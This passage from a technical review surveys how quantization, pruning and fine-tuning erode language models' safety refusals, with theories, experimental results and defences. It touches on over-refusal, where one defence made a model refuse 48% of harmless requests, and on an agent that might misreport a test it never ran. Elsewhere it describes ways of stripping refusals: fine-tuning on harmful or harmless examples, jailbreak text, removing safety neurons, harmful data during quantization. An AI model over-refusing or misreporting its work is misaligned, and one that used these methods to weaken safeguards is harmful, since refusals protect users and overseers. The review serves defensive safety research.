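In Qwen-2.5-7B, rounding the first layer alone to 3 bits eliminated 68.8% of refusals. Separate scales would have prevented 54.5% of that loss (the PCR), leaving a loss of about 31%. In Gemma-2-9B, rounding the worst layer eliminated only 5.4% of refusals, and separate scales prevented all of that loss.

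The comparison needs 20 prompts, but finding the right layer takes at least 50. The procedure takes about 35 minutes on a graphics processor. The result, together with the number of sensitive layers, indicates whether a developer should use finer scales or keep some layers at full precision. When the researchers kept Qwen's first two layers at full precision, its loss of refusals at 4 bits dropped from 90.3% to 1.9%. They report that the diagnostic identified the right kind of protection for all nine of their main models and for one from a family they hadn't studied.

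That record is less conclusive than it sounds. None of the 11 models had a PCR below 50%, so the case in which refusal depends almost entirely on outliers is still hypothetical. The recommendations also didn't always follow the published rules. For Yi-1.5-9B, with a PCR of 50%, the rules call for both finer scales and full precision in the most sensitive layer, but the paper counts finer scales alone as its prescription. For two models, the test needed 50 prompts because 20 produced no lost refusals. PCR counts only lost refusals, so it can't distinguish a net loss of safety from instability like Mistral-7B's.

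### Where safety goes first

| Pattern | Clearest examples |
|---|---|
| Safety falls first | Several 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ versions of small Llama and Mistral models; Yi-1.5-9B with a 3-bit cache |
| Both fall together | Qwen2.5-1.5B with 4-bit AWQ or GPTQ; every model with a 2-bit cache |
| Ability falls first | Llama-3.1-8B with half its weights pruned; Qwen-2.5-72B with a 3-bit cache |
| Both mostly survive | Most models with 8-bit weights; GGUF versions with 4 to 8 bits |

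For 4-bit weights, the choice of method can affect safety more than the number of bits, but no method is always safest. GPTQ reduced safety more than AWQ did in tests by von Rad and colleagues, while Lin and colleagues found that GPTQ usually preserved ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness better.

Larger models seem to keep refusing harmful requests under heavier compression. With a 3-bit cache, Yi-1.5-34B refused almost as many as it did before compression, while the refusal rate of the 9-billion-parameter version fell by 17 points. But the larger model's perplexity more than doubled, so it lost ability before safety. Few of the tested models had more than 10 billion parameters, and none was a leading commercial model, so these patterns may not hold for the largest systems.

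Results from one way of shrinking a model don't carry over to another, even a closely related one. Qwen-2.5-7B kept about 90% of its safety score with 4-bit weights, but with a 4-bit cache it could barely predict text.

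## Why might safety training be easy to lose?

Safety training may be easy to lose because it uses little data or changes the weights only slightly, or because refusals depend on a few sensitive directions in the weights. Limited capacity could add to any of these causes, since refusals help predict few training tokens and so have a low marginal value. Researchers have mostly tested these explanations by training models further rather than by shrinking them.

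Further training can weaken refusals quickly. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two chat models on 100 ordinary, harmless instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe reply rose from 6.2% to 75.4% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 7.3% to 63.6% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Llama also lost about 31% of its MMLU score above the guessing rate, while Qwen lost about 9%, so Qwen shows more clearly that safety can decline more than ability.

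### Too little data

A model that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits, so we can think of training as compressing data. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, treat pretraining and safety training as compressing a very large dataset and a small one together. They argue that any further training mostly damages the model's fit to the small safety dataset, so the model tends to return to its pretrained behaviour. They call this tendency elasticity.

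The theory represents a dataset as a tree in which each branch adds a token and each complete reply has a probability. A model captures only the top layers of the tree, and a larger model captures more of them. When datasets are combined, the probability of each reply is the average of its probabilities in the separate datasets, weighted by dataset size.

Let $k$ be the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the safety data, and let $l$ be the amount of new data relative to the safety data. The theorem covers a large $k$ and a small $l$:

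$$\frac{d\tilde\gamma_{\text{safety}}}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\tilde\gamma_{\text{pretraining}}}{dl}\right).$$

Here $\tilde\gamma$ is a normalized measure of how well the model compresses each dataset, and $\Theta$ means "proportional to, up to a constant factor". If the pretraining data is 1,000 times as large as the safety data, new data changes the fit to the safety data about 1,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. Intuitively, 100 new examples amount to 10% of a set of 1,000 safety examples but only 0.01% of a million pretraining examples.

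However, the theorem doesn't show that the change is harmful. The paper defines $\tilde\gamma$ as a constant minus the compressed length, so a rise in $\tilde\gamma$ means a better fit, but the paper interprets it as a worse one. A direct calculation also shows that the fit to the safety data improves. A mixture that is nearly all pretraining text predicts the safety data badly, and adding a little unrelated data makes the mixture less like pretraining text, which slightly helps on average. The new data would do harm only if it contradicted the safety data, but the theorem assumes the datasets are independent.

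Its other assumptions are also doubtful:

- The model learns all the data jointly. In practice, further training comes after safety training and usually omits the safety examples, which is probably the main reason for forgetting.
- Probabilities in every dataset follow a Pareto distribution (a kind of power law) with the same parameters. Refusals are repetitive, so safety data is probably much more concentrated than pretraining text. Ji and colleagues name this assumption as their main theoretical limitation.
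- The model splits long replies into independent pieces. It therefore can't represent a refusal that depends on something in an earlier piece.

The experiments don't depend on the theorem. In one, Ji and colleagues saved a version of a model after each third of its fine-tuning and trained these versions to imitate one another's replies. They compared the loss when a later version imitated an earlier one with the loss in the opposite direction. These are the results for safety data:

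| Base model | Second version imitates first | First imitates second | Third imitates first | First imitates third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.2730 | 0.2809 | 0.2845 | 0.2883 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.2419 | 0.2439 | 0.2464 | 0.2606 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2097 | 0.2156 | 0.2277 | 0.2709 |

Going back to an earlier version was easier in all 27 comparisons across three datasets, but often only slightly. The earlier versions' replies may simply have been more predictable, and each later version had already passed through the earlier state.

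The main experiment trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe replies, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe replies started out safer, but they lost that safety faster and ended up less safe than models trained on fewer. The decline then slowed, which Ji and colleagues interpret as the model nearing its pretrained behaviour. The effect isn't specific to safety, since they found the same pattern when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones, or the reverse.

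Models with more pretraining data also declined faster at first, as the data-volume explanation predicts. But in a comparison of Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, larger models declined faster at first too. The theorem doesn't predict this, because its formula has no term for model size. If the cause were simply a shortage of capacity, larger models should decline more slowly, since they have more room for both old and new behaviour.

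The result also seems to conflict with earlier evidence that larger models forget much less, cited in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). But larger models also learn more from each example. If the new examples teach unsafe replies, a model that learns faster will stop refusing sooner. Fine-tuning models of different sizes on harmless text would be a better test of forgetting.

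Guo and colleagues did use harmless text, though not across a range of sizes. They gave the two chat models extra safety training with either 256 or about 10,000 examples, after which neither model gave any unsafe replies on the test. They then fine-tuned the models on 100 harmless examples from one of two datasets, Alpaca or Dolly:

| Model and harmless data | Unsafe replies after 256 safety examples | After about 10,000 |
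|---|---|---|
| Llama, Alpaca | 85.7% | 59.6% |
| Llama, Dolly | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 72.4% | 67.5% |
| Qwen, Dolly | 79.6% | 67.8% |

Unlike in the experiments with unsafe replies, more safety data helped in every case, but most harmful requests still got unsafe answers even with about 40 times as much. The total amount of safety data differed by a factor of less than 40, because the developers had already given both models safety training.

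Safety training also seems easier to lose when its data is less varied. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained models on four sets of safe replies, ranging from one fixed template to many styles. Models trained on the narrower sets lost their safety faster during later training, even when that training used only harmless instructions.

Their explanation is that each training step lowers the probability of whatever the model currently favours, unless the new data supports it. In a simplified case, the resulting pull on safety is

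$$-s\sum_i a_i^2 + (1-s)\sum_j b_j^2,$$

where $s$ is the probability of a safe reply, and $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the probabilities of particular tokens within safe and unsafe replies. A negative value means a pull away from safety. If every refusal starts with the same word, the first sum is 1. If refusals start with ten different words equally often, it is 0.1, and the pull away from safety is about a tenth as strong. Huang, Chen and Dong couldn't measure these forces in real models, so their experiments test only the general pattern.

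The formula is symmetrical, so it also predicts that bad behaviour learned in fine-tuning will be easy to lose. In experiments, a few steps of harmless training did remove most of it. But the original safety training left a trace. Even when models had returned to their original rate of safe replies, they still gave the safe training examples a higher probability than before, and the increase was larger after longer safety training. They also relearned safety faster. A pull toward pretrained behaviour can't explain this trace on its own.

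### Changes too small to survive rounding

Safety training usually moves the weights only a little from their pretrained values, so rounding the weights afterwards may undo some of it. Suppose the permitted values are 0.1 apart and safety training moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.34. Both values round to 0.3, so the change disappears. With 8 bits, the gaps are much narrower and most of the change survives. This fits the finding that models usually still refuse harmful requests after their weights are rounded to 8 bits.

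But rounding doesn't remove every small change. If many weights each move by 0.02, about a fifth of them will round to the next permitted value, a full 0.1 away. The average change is still 0.02, with noise added. Rounding should therefore do the most damage to behaviour that depends on few weights, because the noise doesn't average out.

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, cite evidence that quantization can bring back material that a model had learned to suppress. They also point out that the usual quantization methods have no separate term for safety. They compared pretrained, fine-tuned and quantized versions of Llama-3.1-8B, storing both the weights and the network's internal activity in 4 bits:

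| Version | Accuracy on safety questions | Average on 11 other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 50.3% | 67.2% |
| Fine-tuned | 62.6% | 68.0% |
| Fine-tuned, then GPTQ | 36.6% | 36.5% |
| Fine-tuned, then OSTQuant | 57.5% | 65.3% |
| Fine-tuned, then Wee and colleagues' method | 60.1% | 65.5% |

A model quantized with OSTQuant, a recent method, lost about 40% of its gain on safety questions from fine-tuning, while its other scores fell by less than 3 points. We would expect this if rounding undid changes made late in training. With GPTQ, though, the safety score fell well below the pretrained model's and the other scores collapsed, so the damage was general.

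The new method keeps the quantized model close to the fine-tuned model and pushes it away from the pretrained model where those two models differ most. It preserved about 80% of the gain in Llama-3.1-8B, but it beat OSTQuant by only 0.8 points in Llama 2 7B and 0.3 in Qwen2-7B. The benchmark scores answers to questions about safety, which may not reflect whether a model refuses harmful requests.

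Undone safety training doesn't easily explain Kaya's results, in which the 4-bit Llama complied with fewer jailbreaks than the original. A return to pretrained behaviour should have made it comply with more. Undone safety training may explain some lost refusals, but quantization can clearly affect refusals in other ways.

### A few sensitive directions

Much of a model's refusal behaviour seems to depend on a small share of its weights. We might expect this to protect refusals, because training on an unrelated task should rarely affect those weights. If safety depended on 10 directions out of a billion and training moved the weights at random, about one part in 100 million of the squared movement would fall in those directions.

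Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that training may start by avoiding these directions and then curve into them. They approximate the loss of safety from a change in weights, $\Delta\theta$, as

$$\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta.$$

The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how much the model's replies change when the weights move in each direction. The replies change sharply in a few directions and hardly change in most of the others.

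Take a model with two weights that both start at zero. Weight $x$ helps with the new task, and safety depends on weight $y$. Suppose the loss on the new task is $-x + cxy$, where $c$ is the strength of the link between them. At first, changing $y$ has no effect on this loss, so training moves only $x$. Once $x$ has grown, changing $y$ does reduce the loss, so training begins to move it too. Early in training, after time $t$, $x$ is about $t$ and $y$ has moved by about $ct^2/2$. If the curvature of safety in the direction of $y$ is $\lambda$, the loss of safety is

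$$\tfrac12\lambda y^2 \approx \tfrac18\lambda c^2t^4.$$

Training for twice as long does 16 times as much damage, so a model could seem safe for a while and then fail quickly. A defence that blocked movement toward $y$ only at the start of training would have no effect, because there is no such movement at that point.

Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which sets a lower limit on the damage early in training if the new task is linked strongly enough to the sensitive directions. In two models, with 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters, they found that curvature was concentrated in a few directions. Measuring the link would have taken too much computing, so the central step in the argument is untested in real models.

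They call the damage inevitable under their conditions, but it didn't always occur in their experiments. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-3B had an average harmfulness score of 1.11 on a scale from 1 to 5. After training on 100 school mathematics problems, it scored 1.38 if all the weights could change and 1.10 with a LoRA adapter. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 1.24 to 3.42 if all the weights could change and to 3.63 with LoRA. When all the weights could change, datasets that moved the weights more in the sensitive directions generally did more harm, with one exception. With LoRA, there was no such clear relationship.

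Guo and colleagues offer a different geometric explanation. They conclude that the model still recognizes harmful requests after fine-tuning, but that fine-tuning disrupts the final steps that turn this recognition into a refusal. In their tests, safety training reduced the curvature of refusal about a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, curvature rose 11-fold in part of the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions.

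The rise in curvature may be a result of losing refusals rather than the cause. The researchers calculated curvature from how strongly examples of refusals would change the weights. These changes are tiny when a model is already certain to refuse and larger when it isn't, so losing refusals would raise the measured curvature. The researchers also copied the last layer's output from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 97% of its original preference for refusing. But the last layer's output almost entirely determines the next token, so this result is weak evidence about where the damage began.

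Better evidence comes from how easily refusals returned. After the 100-example fine-tuning, training on 10 safety examples reduced unsafe replies to zero, though a model that refused everything would get the same score. Starting each reply with words such as "I'm sorry" reduced unsafe replies from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama version with 256 safety examples. Much of what the model needed in order to refuse therefore seems to have survived, as the demoted answers did in pruned models.

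Guo and colleagues also tested whether the damage comes from harmless examples that happen to push the weights against safety. When they chose the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety by one measure, unsafe replies in this version of Llama fell from 83.0% to 54.2%. So the direction of the training matters, but avoiding an obvious conflict with safety doesn't fully prevent the damage. The result fits Springer and colleagues' theory, but it would also fit any other kind of gradual drift.

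### What safety training costs in ability

Safety training can also damage other abilities. If safety and ability compete for limited capacity, small models should lose more, and two early studies seemed to show this.

Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, put 14 sample conversations with a polite, helpful assistant before each test question. On programming tests, this lowered the scores of smaller models but raised those of models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, it lowered scores slightly, by a similar amount across model sizes. But a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, and none of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request. The smaller models probably did worse on the programming tests because they had difficulty with the long prompt,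 not because of competition for storage.

Bai and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning from people's judgements of which replies were more helpful or less harmful. When models answered without worked examples, this training lowered average accuracy on seven tests in small models but raised it in models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. The larger models improved on every test except TriviaQA, which measures recall of facts. This exception fits the idea that facts compete for space, but it is only one test. The training combined helpfulness with harmlessness, so we can't tell how much of the lost accuracy came from the safety part. Bai and colleagues warn that studying only small models could give the wrong impression of larger ones.

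Later work shows that larger models can also lose ability. *Safety Tax* (2025) tested models trained to reason at length, including one with 32 billion parameters. Safety training restored refusals that the reasoning training had weakened, but it reduced reasoning accuracy. Training on a dataset of direct refusals made the models safer than training on another safety dataset, but it also reduced accuracy more.

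The loss of reasoning ability from safety training seems to depend heavily on how the safety examples are written. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that rewrites the examples to resemble the model's own writing. Compared with ordinary training on direct refusals, this improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% while keeping the model safe. Reasoning declined more when the examples were less like the model's own writing. If rewriting the examples can avoid so much of the loss, the model must have had enough capacity for both abilities.

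Other evidence suggests that size isn't the main factor. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) measured how much more often models refused sensitive questions about culture than ordinary ones. Across 17 models, this measure had a correlation of only 0.17 with model size, which is compatible with no relationship. Within two model families, it rose with each further stage of training. Refusing to answer isn't the same as losing an ability, though. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the loss of ability from safety training as partly recoverable, with some models improving instead.

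### An experiment that could separate the causes

Existing experiments usually change several things at once. More safety examples often mean more training steps and larger changes to the weights, and larger models learn faster. To separate the causes, researchers could pretrain many models on the same text and vary these factors independently. They would continue safety training until every model refused equally often, then damage copies of each model in two ways, by rounding the weights to 4 bits and by fine-tuning on harmless text.

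| Explanation | What should preserve refusals |
|---|---|
| Too little data | More safety examples, even if the weights move no further |
| Changes too small to survive rounding | Larger changes to the weights from the same examples, at least when the weights are rounded |
| A few sensitive directions | Keeping later training out of those directions throughout, while allowing equally large changes elsewhere |
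| Shortage of capacity | A larger model, with everything else equal |

The experiment also needs a comparison behaviour unrelated to safety, such as declining to discuss chess. Researchers would teach it at the same stage as safety refusals, with the same number of examples. If models lost both equally quickly, the cause would be late or brief training rather than anything special about safety. Guo and colleagues' comparison with science questions can't settle this, because Llama already answered 92.6% of them correctly before extra training on science.

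Some models should also see the safety examples during pretraining instead of afterwards. If their refusals lasted longer with the same number of examples, timing would matter as well as volume. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding artificial text about well-behaved AI to pretraining barely affected general ability, so this looks practical. The researchers would also need to test the models with prompts designed to draw out bad behaviour. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), models with different pretraining curricula seemed equally well behaved after fine-tuning, and only prompts of this kind revealed the difference.

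## Can losses be predicted well enough to guide safety training?

Researchers can predict fairly well which groups of facts a language model will fail to recall, but not which individual facts. They have no comparable way to predict the loss of refusals or honesty. A developer can therefore use the predictions to decide what to protect and test first, but not what is safe to ignore.

To guide safety training, a prediction has to specify which content is at risk, come early enough for the developer to act before the loss, and hold for models that weren't used to make it. Rare material is lost first on average, but a developer can't tell from this which answers to check in the next model.

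### Predicting what a model can recall

The study of invented references by Smith and colleagues also produced a formula for recall. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and scored more than 8,900 references from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For the 16 models that use all their parameters on every token, the best fit was

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48\log_{10}P + 0.46\log_{10}S - 5.19).$$

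Here $P$ is the number of parameters in billions, and $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The researchers couldn't see the models' training data, so they used $S$ as a stand-in for how often a topic appears in it. Multiplying the number of parameters by 10 raises the predicted score as much as multiplying the number of works on the topic by about 1,600.

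The formula gives these predictions for a heavily studied topic and an obscure one:

| Parameters | Climate change (1.2 million works) | Preventing school dropout in rural areas (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 1.6 trillion | 0.91 | 0.56 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro provides a small test of the formula on a new model. It has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only some of them for each token, so it wasn't one of the 16 models used to derive the formula. It scored 0.90 on climate change, almost exactly as predicted, and 0.43 on rural school dropout, somewhat worse than predicted. Across all 24 topics, however, its scores had almost no correlation with the number of works (0.02, compared with a median of 0.55 for the 38 models). Smith and colleagues think this is because it did well on nearly every topic.

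The formula explains 60% of the variance in scores across the 16 models and 24 topics. Size alone explains 42%, and the topic adds 18%. The paper compares the 60% with 74% to 94% within single model families, but the family figures come from fitting each model's average score to its size, with only three to six models per family. The same kind of fit across all 16 models explains 79%, so limiting the fit to models that share a design helps much less than the paper's comparison suggests.

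Smith co-founded the service that checked whether the references were real. In a test by the other four authors, its ratings matched those of human reviewers 94.4% of the time.

*Predicting Large Language Model Capabilities on Closed-Book QA Tasks* (2025) comes closer to an advance prediction, because its researchers could search the training data. They trained models with 1.6 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens, then tested these and a smaller open model on 12,468 facts, asking about each in 20 ways.

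Their measure combines how often a fact appears with how specific its subject and answer are. "Apple" appears in many unrelated contexts, so a model may find it harder to link to a headquarters than "Nvidia". If $P(s,o)$ is the share of paragraphs that contain both the subject and the answer, and $P(s)$ and $P(o)$ are the shares that contain each one, the measure starts from

$$I(s,o) = P(s,o)\,\log\frac{P(s,o)}{P(s)P(o)}.$$

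The researchers rescaled the logarithm of this number to between 0 and 1, then raised it to the power $1 + 1/\Phi$, where $\Phi$ is the model's size in billions of parameters. A fact at 0.5 on this scale would score 0.25 for a 1-billion-parameter model and 0.47 for a 10-billion-parameter model.

The measure explained 84% to 86% of the variance in recall, compared with 68% to 75% for counting shared paragraphs. But the researchers calculated these percentages after grouping facts with similar scores and averaging their recall. For individual facts, the typical error was 21 to 24 percentage points. The fit was also weaker within a single kind of fact, such as birthplaces.

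The role of model size is less well tested than the formula suggests. The paper reports the fit separately for each model, and within one model the exponent is the same for every fact. The exponent can make the relationship between score and recall more linear, but it can't change which facts score highest. A better test would fit one equation to some of the models and use it to predict recall in another.

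Some of the failures are large:

| Fact | Paragraphs with both subject and answer | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The sports club Csepel SC is based in Budapest | 172 | 65.5% |
| Liis Lemsalu is a citizen of Estonia | 160 | 57.0% |
| The capital of Ohio is Columbus | 1.2 million | 19.3% |
| Paris is located in Europe | 3.8 million | 4.3% |

The paper uses these cases to show that specificity matters, but its own measure ranks them in the wrong order. By the published formula, $I$ is about 5,900 times as high for Paris as for Csepel SC. The test is part of the problem because it gives no credit to a model that correctly completes "Paris is located in" with "France".

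### From groups to a single fact

If a formula correctly gives each of 100 facts a 70% chance of being recalled, a developer can expect the model to miss about 30 of them but can't tell which. That may be good enough for trivia, but it isn't if one of the facts is a dangerous drug interaction.

Real predictions are less certain than that. In the middle of its range, Smith and colleagues' formula was typically off by about 0.18, even though each score already averaged up to ten references. Models of the same size differed by as much as 0.23, which is about the gain from a tenfold increase in size within three of the four families. Training therefore has a large effect that neither size nor topic frequency captures.

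Both studies also compared models that developers had trained at different sizes, and neither predicts what a finished model will lose when compressed. The original model's uncertainty is a better guide to that, but it only shows which answers may change, not whether they will get better or worse. It also doesn't show whether refusals will weaken or strengthen. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that quantization can do either.

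### Can anyone count a behaviour?

A program can't easily count examples of honesty the way it can count paragraphs that mention both Ohio and Columbus, because "all the tests passed" may be true in one conversation and false in another. Refusals are easier to find, but a hundred refusals in safety training probably don't have the same effect as a hundred scattered through the pretraining text. Reinforcement learning makes counting harder still, since it changes behaviour through rewards rather than a fixed set of examples.

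The theory still suggests rough predictions for particular behaviours. The three that follow are inferences, and no experiment has tested them.

Refusing common harmful requests, such as how to build a bomb, is probably frequent in safety training and fairly simple. The model can rely on a few obvious words in the request, and many refusals start the same way. A small model should therefore learn this behaviour early. But it may also lose it easily in later fine-tuning, since safety training on less varied replies wears off faster, as Huang, Chen and Dong found. The theory gives no firm prediction about the effect of shrinking a model. In Kadadekar's audit, some 4-bit models stopped refusing most of the direct requests they had refused before.

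Suppose a user mentions having swallowed a poison whose effects appear only days later, but says they feel fine. Advice to call for help is common in training text, but the fact that this particular poison is dangerous even when someone feels well may be very rare. A small or heavily pruned model should lose the rare fact first and keep its fluent, caring tone, so it might reassure the user. This is the firmest of the three predictions because the behaviour depends on a fact whose appearances in the training text researchers could count.

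The loss of honesty under pressure is the hardest to predict. Suppose a manager tells an AI agent that a report must go out today, and the agent has to admit that it never ran one of the tests. It must keep track of what it did, notice that the report would be false, and put honesty ahead of the request. If each ability works 90% of the time and they fail independently, all three work only about 73% of the time. This suggests that honesty under pressure is more fragile than a simple refusal. But keeping track of events also helps with many ordinary tasks, so ordinary training should protect that ability. The theory doesn't show which effect is larger.

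A developer can set priorities without knowing exactly how likely each loss is. The value of protecting a behaviour depends on the chance of losing it, how often it matters in use and how much harm its loss would do. A trivia question may come up a thousand times as often as a poisoning, but a wrong answer about the poison could kill someone, while a wrong trivia answer might waste a minute. If the chance of losing the fact about the poison is between 10% and 50%, that uncertainty changes its priority by up to a factor of five, which is far less than the difference in harm. Better predictions would matter most for choosing among behaviours that are about equally important.

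### Protecting safety before shrinking

The simplest protection is more safety training. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 100 extra steps of it and then quantized the model. They also tried a further refinement designed to make safety survive small changes to the weights. The table shows the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer, according to one of their three measures:

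| Precision | Original | With extra safety training | With refinement as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unquantized | 10.7% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| 4-bit weights | 21.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 4-bit weights and internal activity | 25.7% | 14.7% | 12.3% |

Extra training lowered the model's rate of harmful answers before quantization and also reduced how much quantization raised it. Rounding the weights to 4 bits added 10.3 points to the original model's rate, but only 2.3 points after the extra training. The extra training also reduced general ability, with average accuracy on 11 other tests falling from 67.8% to 66.5% in the unquantized model and from 65.3% to 62.7% with 4-bit weights. The evaluation didn't count needless refusals, so part of the improvement may come from the model refusing more requests of any kind.

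The refinement moves the weights a little way in a random direction $v$, then the same distance the opposite way, and compares the safety loss $f$ at the two points:

$$g = \frac{f(\theta + \beta v) - f(\theta - \beta v)}{2\beta}\,v.$$

Here $\theta$ is the current weights and $\beta$ sets the size of the move. Training then shifts the weights against $g$, toward the side with the lower loss. Because the method measures the loss around the current weights rather than at them, it favours places where the loss stays low nearby, which should help the model tolerate rounding. It added only 13% to the training time, but most of the improvement came from the extra safety training. The refinement did help with 4-bit weights on the other two measures. For example, when the researchers judged replies by whether they opened with a refusal, the rate of harmful answers fell from 13.7% to 10.0%.

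Another approach is to make safety depend on more of the network. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) first looked for the neurons whose responses differed most between harmful requests and closely matched harmless ones. They then gave the model more safety training while switching these neurons off in stages, most important first, so that other parts of the network had to take over. Afterward, they switched them all back on.

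They tested the result with an attack that finds and removes a model's safety neurons. Safety training with those neurons switched off reduced the harmfulness of Gemma 2 2B's answers under this attack from 0.71 to 0.23, on a scale from 0 to 1. The same training reduced it only to 0.52 with no neurons switched off and to 0.50 with random neurons switched off, so most of the benefit came from targeting the safety neurons. In Llama-3-8B, the full method reduced the score from 0.81 to 0.11.

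The losses in ability were small but uneven. Across four models, MMLU scores changed by between −3.2 and +0.7 points, and Llama-3-8B lost 3.7 points on harder school science questions. The attack removes safety neurons on purpose, whereas ordinary pruning and rounding affect weights for other reasons. Spreading safety more widely would probably help with pruning and rounding too, but this is an inference from the attack results.

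### Protecting safety while shrinking

A developer who prunes with calibration data can include the behaviour to be protected. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used Wanda to remove half the weights from two Llama models. In one version, the calibration data consisted of harmful requests with refusals, and in the other it consisted of ordinary instructions. They counted a request as answered if the reply contained no typical refusal phrase:

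| Harmful requests answered | Unpruned | Calibrated on refusals | Calibrated on ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, plain requests | 16% | 17% | 17% |
| Llama 2 7B, with text added to defeat refusals | 9% | 13% | 24% |
| Llama 3 8B, plain requests | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B, with text added to defeat refusals | 1% | 4% | 13% |

Llama 2 answered more of the plain requests than of the requests designed to trick it, possibly because the plain ones lacked the usual chat formatting. Calibrating on refusals helped most against the trick requests. However, the test used only 100 requests, drawn from the same collection as the calibration data, so the gain may be smaller for other kinds of harm.

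Calibration data doesn't always matter this much. According to *Frequency Matters* (2026), choosing calibration text by word frequency instead of by another method changed most ability scores by less than a point when Wanda removed a quarter of the weights. In *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), calibrating quantization on worked mathematics solutions instead of web text only slightly reduced the damage to reasoning models' safety. Neither study chose the text for its safety content, so their results don't contradict Chhabra and Khalili.

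Using harmful examples during quantization can make a model much more likely to comply with harmful requests. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested methods that fine-tune a model on a few examples as part of quantizing it. Before quantization, Llama 2 7B complied with 0.3% of harmful requests. After 4-bit quantization with one of these methods, AQLM, it complied with 18.5% when the ten examples were harmless and 77.4% when they were harmful. The 8-bit figures were nearly as high, at 17.1% and 75.3%, so the fine-tuning probably caused most of the increase, not the lower precision.

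The paper's figure for AWQ, which doesn't fine-tune the model, is also high at 42.4%, but the researchers used unusual settings for choosing each token. With those settings, even the unquantized model complied with 29.8% of requests.

Developers can also change the rule that decides which weights to remove. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) describes a method that preserves the parts of the network involved in refusal. With 30% of Llama 2 7B pruned, the model correctly chose whether to refuse 74.1% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the ordinary version of the method. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) describes a method that removes weights that contribute to unsafe answers, which lowered the rate of such answers to about 4% in two Mistral models. By contrast, removing 3% of a model's weights uniformly in a single pass reduced its usefulness score from 8.07 to 2.70.

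Quantization offers a similar choice. Wee and colleagues' method, which pushes the quantized model away from its pretrained version, took about 26 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 22 for the method it builds on. The developer also needs a copy of the pretrained model. The gain in safety may be smaller than the headline result. Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.1% on safety questions with the best push strength, 58.1% to 59.0% with other strengths, and 57.5% with no push.

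In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) used quantization to repair damage from earlier fine-tuning. For each layer, they trained a simple classifier on the original model's internal activity to separate harmful from harmless requests. They then chose the rounding settings to keep the activity for harmless requests nearly unchanged and push the activity for harmful requests further to the harmful side of the classifier's boundary.

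They tested this on versions of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on data that contained up to 20% harmful examples. On average, the rate of harmful answers fell from 37.3% to 7.6%, while accuracy on a general test fell only from 47.9% to 47.2%. The repair took about 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card. These models used 8 bits, where rounding does little damage, and none had more than 9 billion parameters. The results show that quantization can restore safety, but they don't show that it would do so at the low precisions where quantization itself is the problem.

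Chen and colleagues instead repair a model after quantizing it. They use the original model's replies as a guide and adjust only the weights that matter most for safety. They report that this restores the original model's level of safety. Wee and colleagues object that the repair needs extra data and keeps some weights at higher precision, which reduces the savings from quantization.

### When the score improves but the behaviour doesn't

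All these methods protect whatever their developers measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that optimizing an incomplete measure can damage what it leaves out, and quantization results show a mild version of this. Wee and colleagues compared four objectives on the same model, and each did best on only one measure. One reproduced the original outputs most closely, another had the lowest perplexity, a third scored highest on MMLU, and their own did best on safety questions.

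Wee and colleagues also checked whether models that scored better on safety questions behaved more safely. In Qwen2-7B, their method did best on both safety questions and jailbreak resistance. Most of the other methods did worse than the original model on at least one of the two.

A model's refusal scores can improve because it refuses too much, including harmless requests. When Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested a rival defence called Deep Refusal on Llama-3-8B, the model resisted attacks well but refused 48% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. With their own method, it refused 1%. That figure may understate the problem, because they trained on 150 requests from the same set and tested on the other 100.

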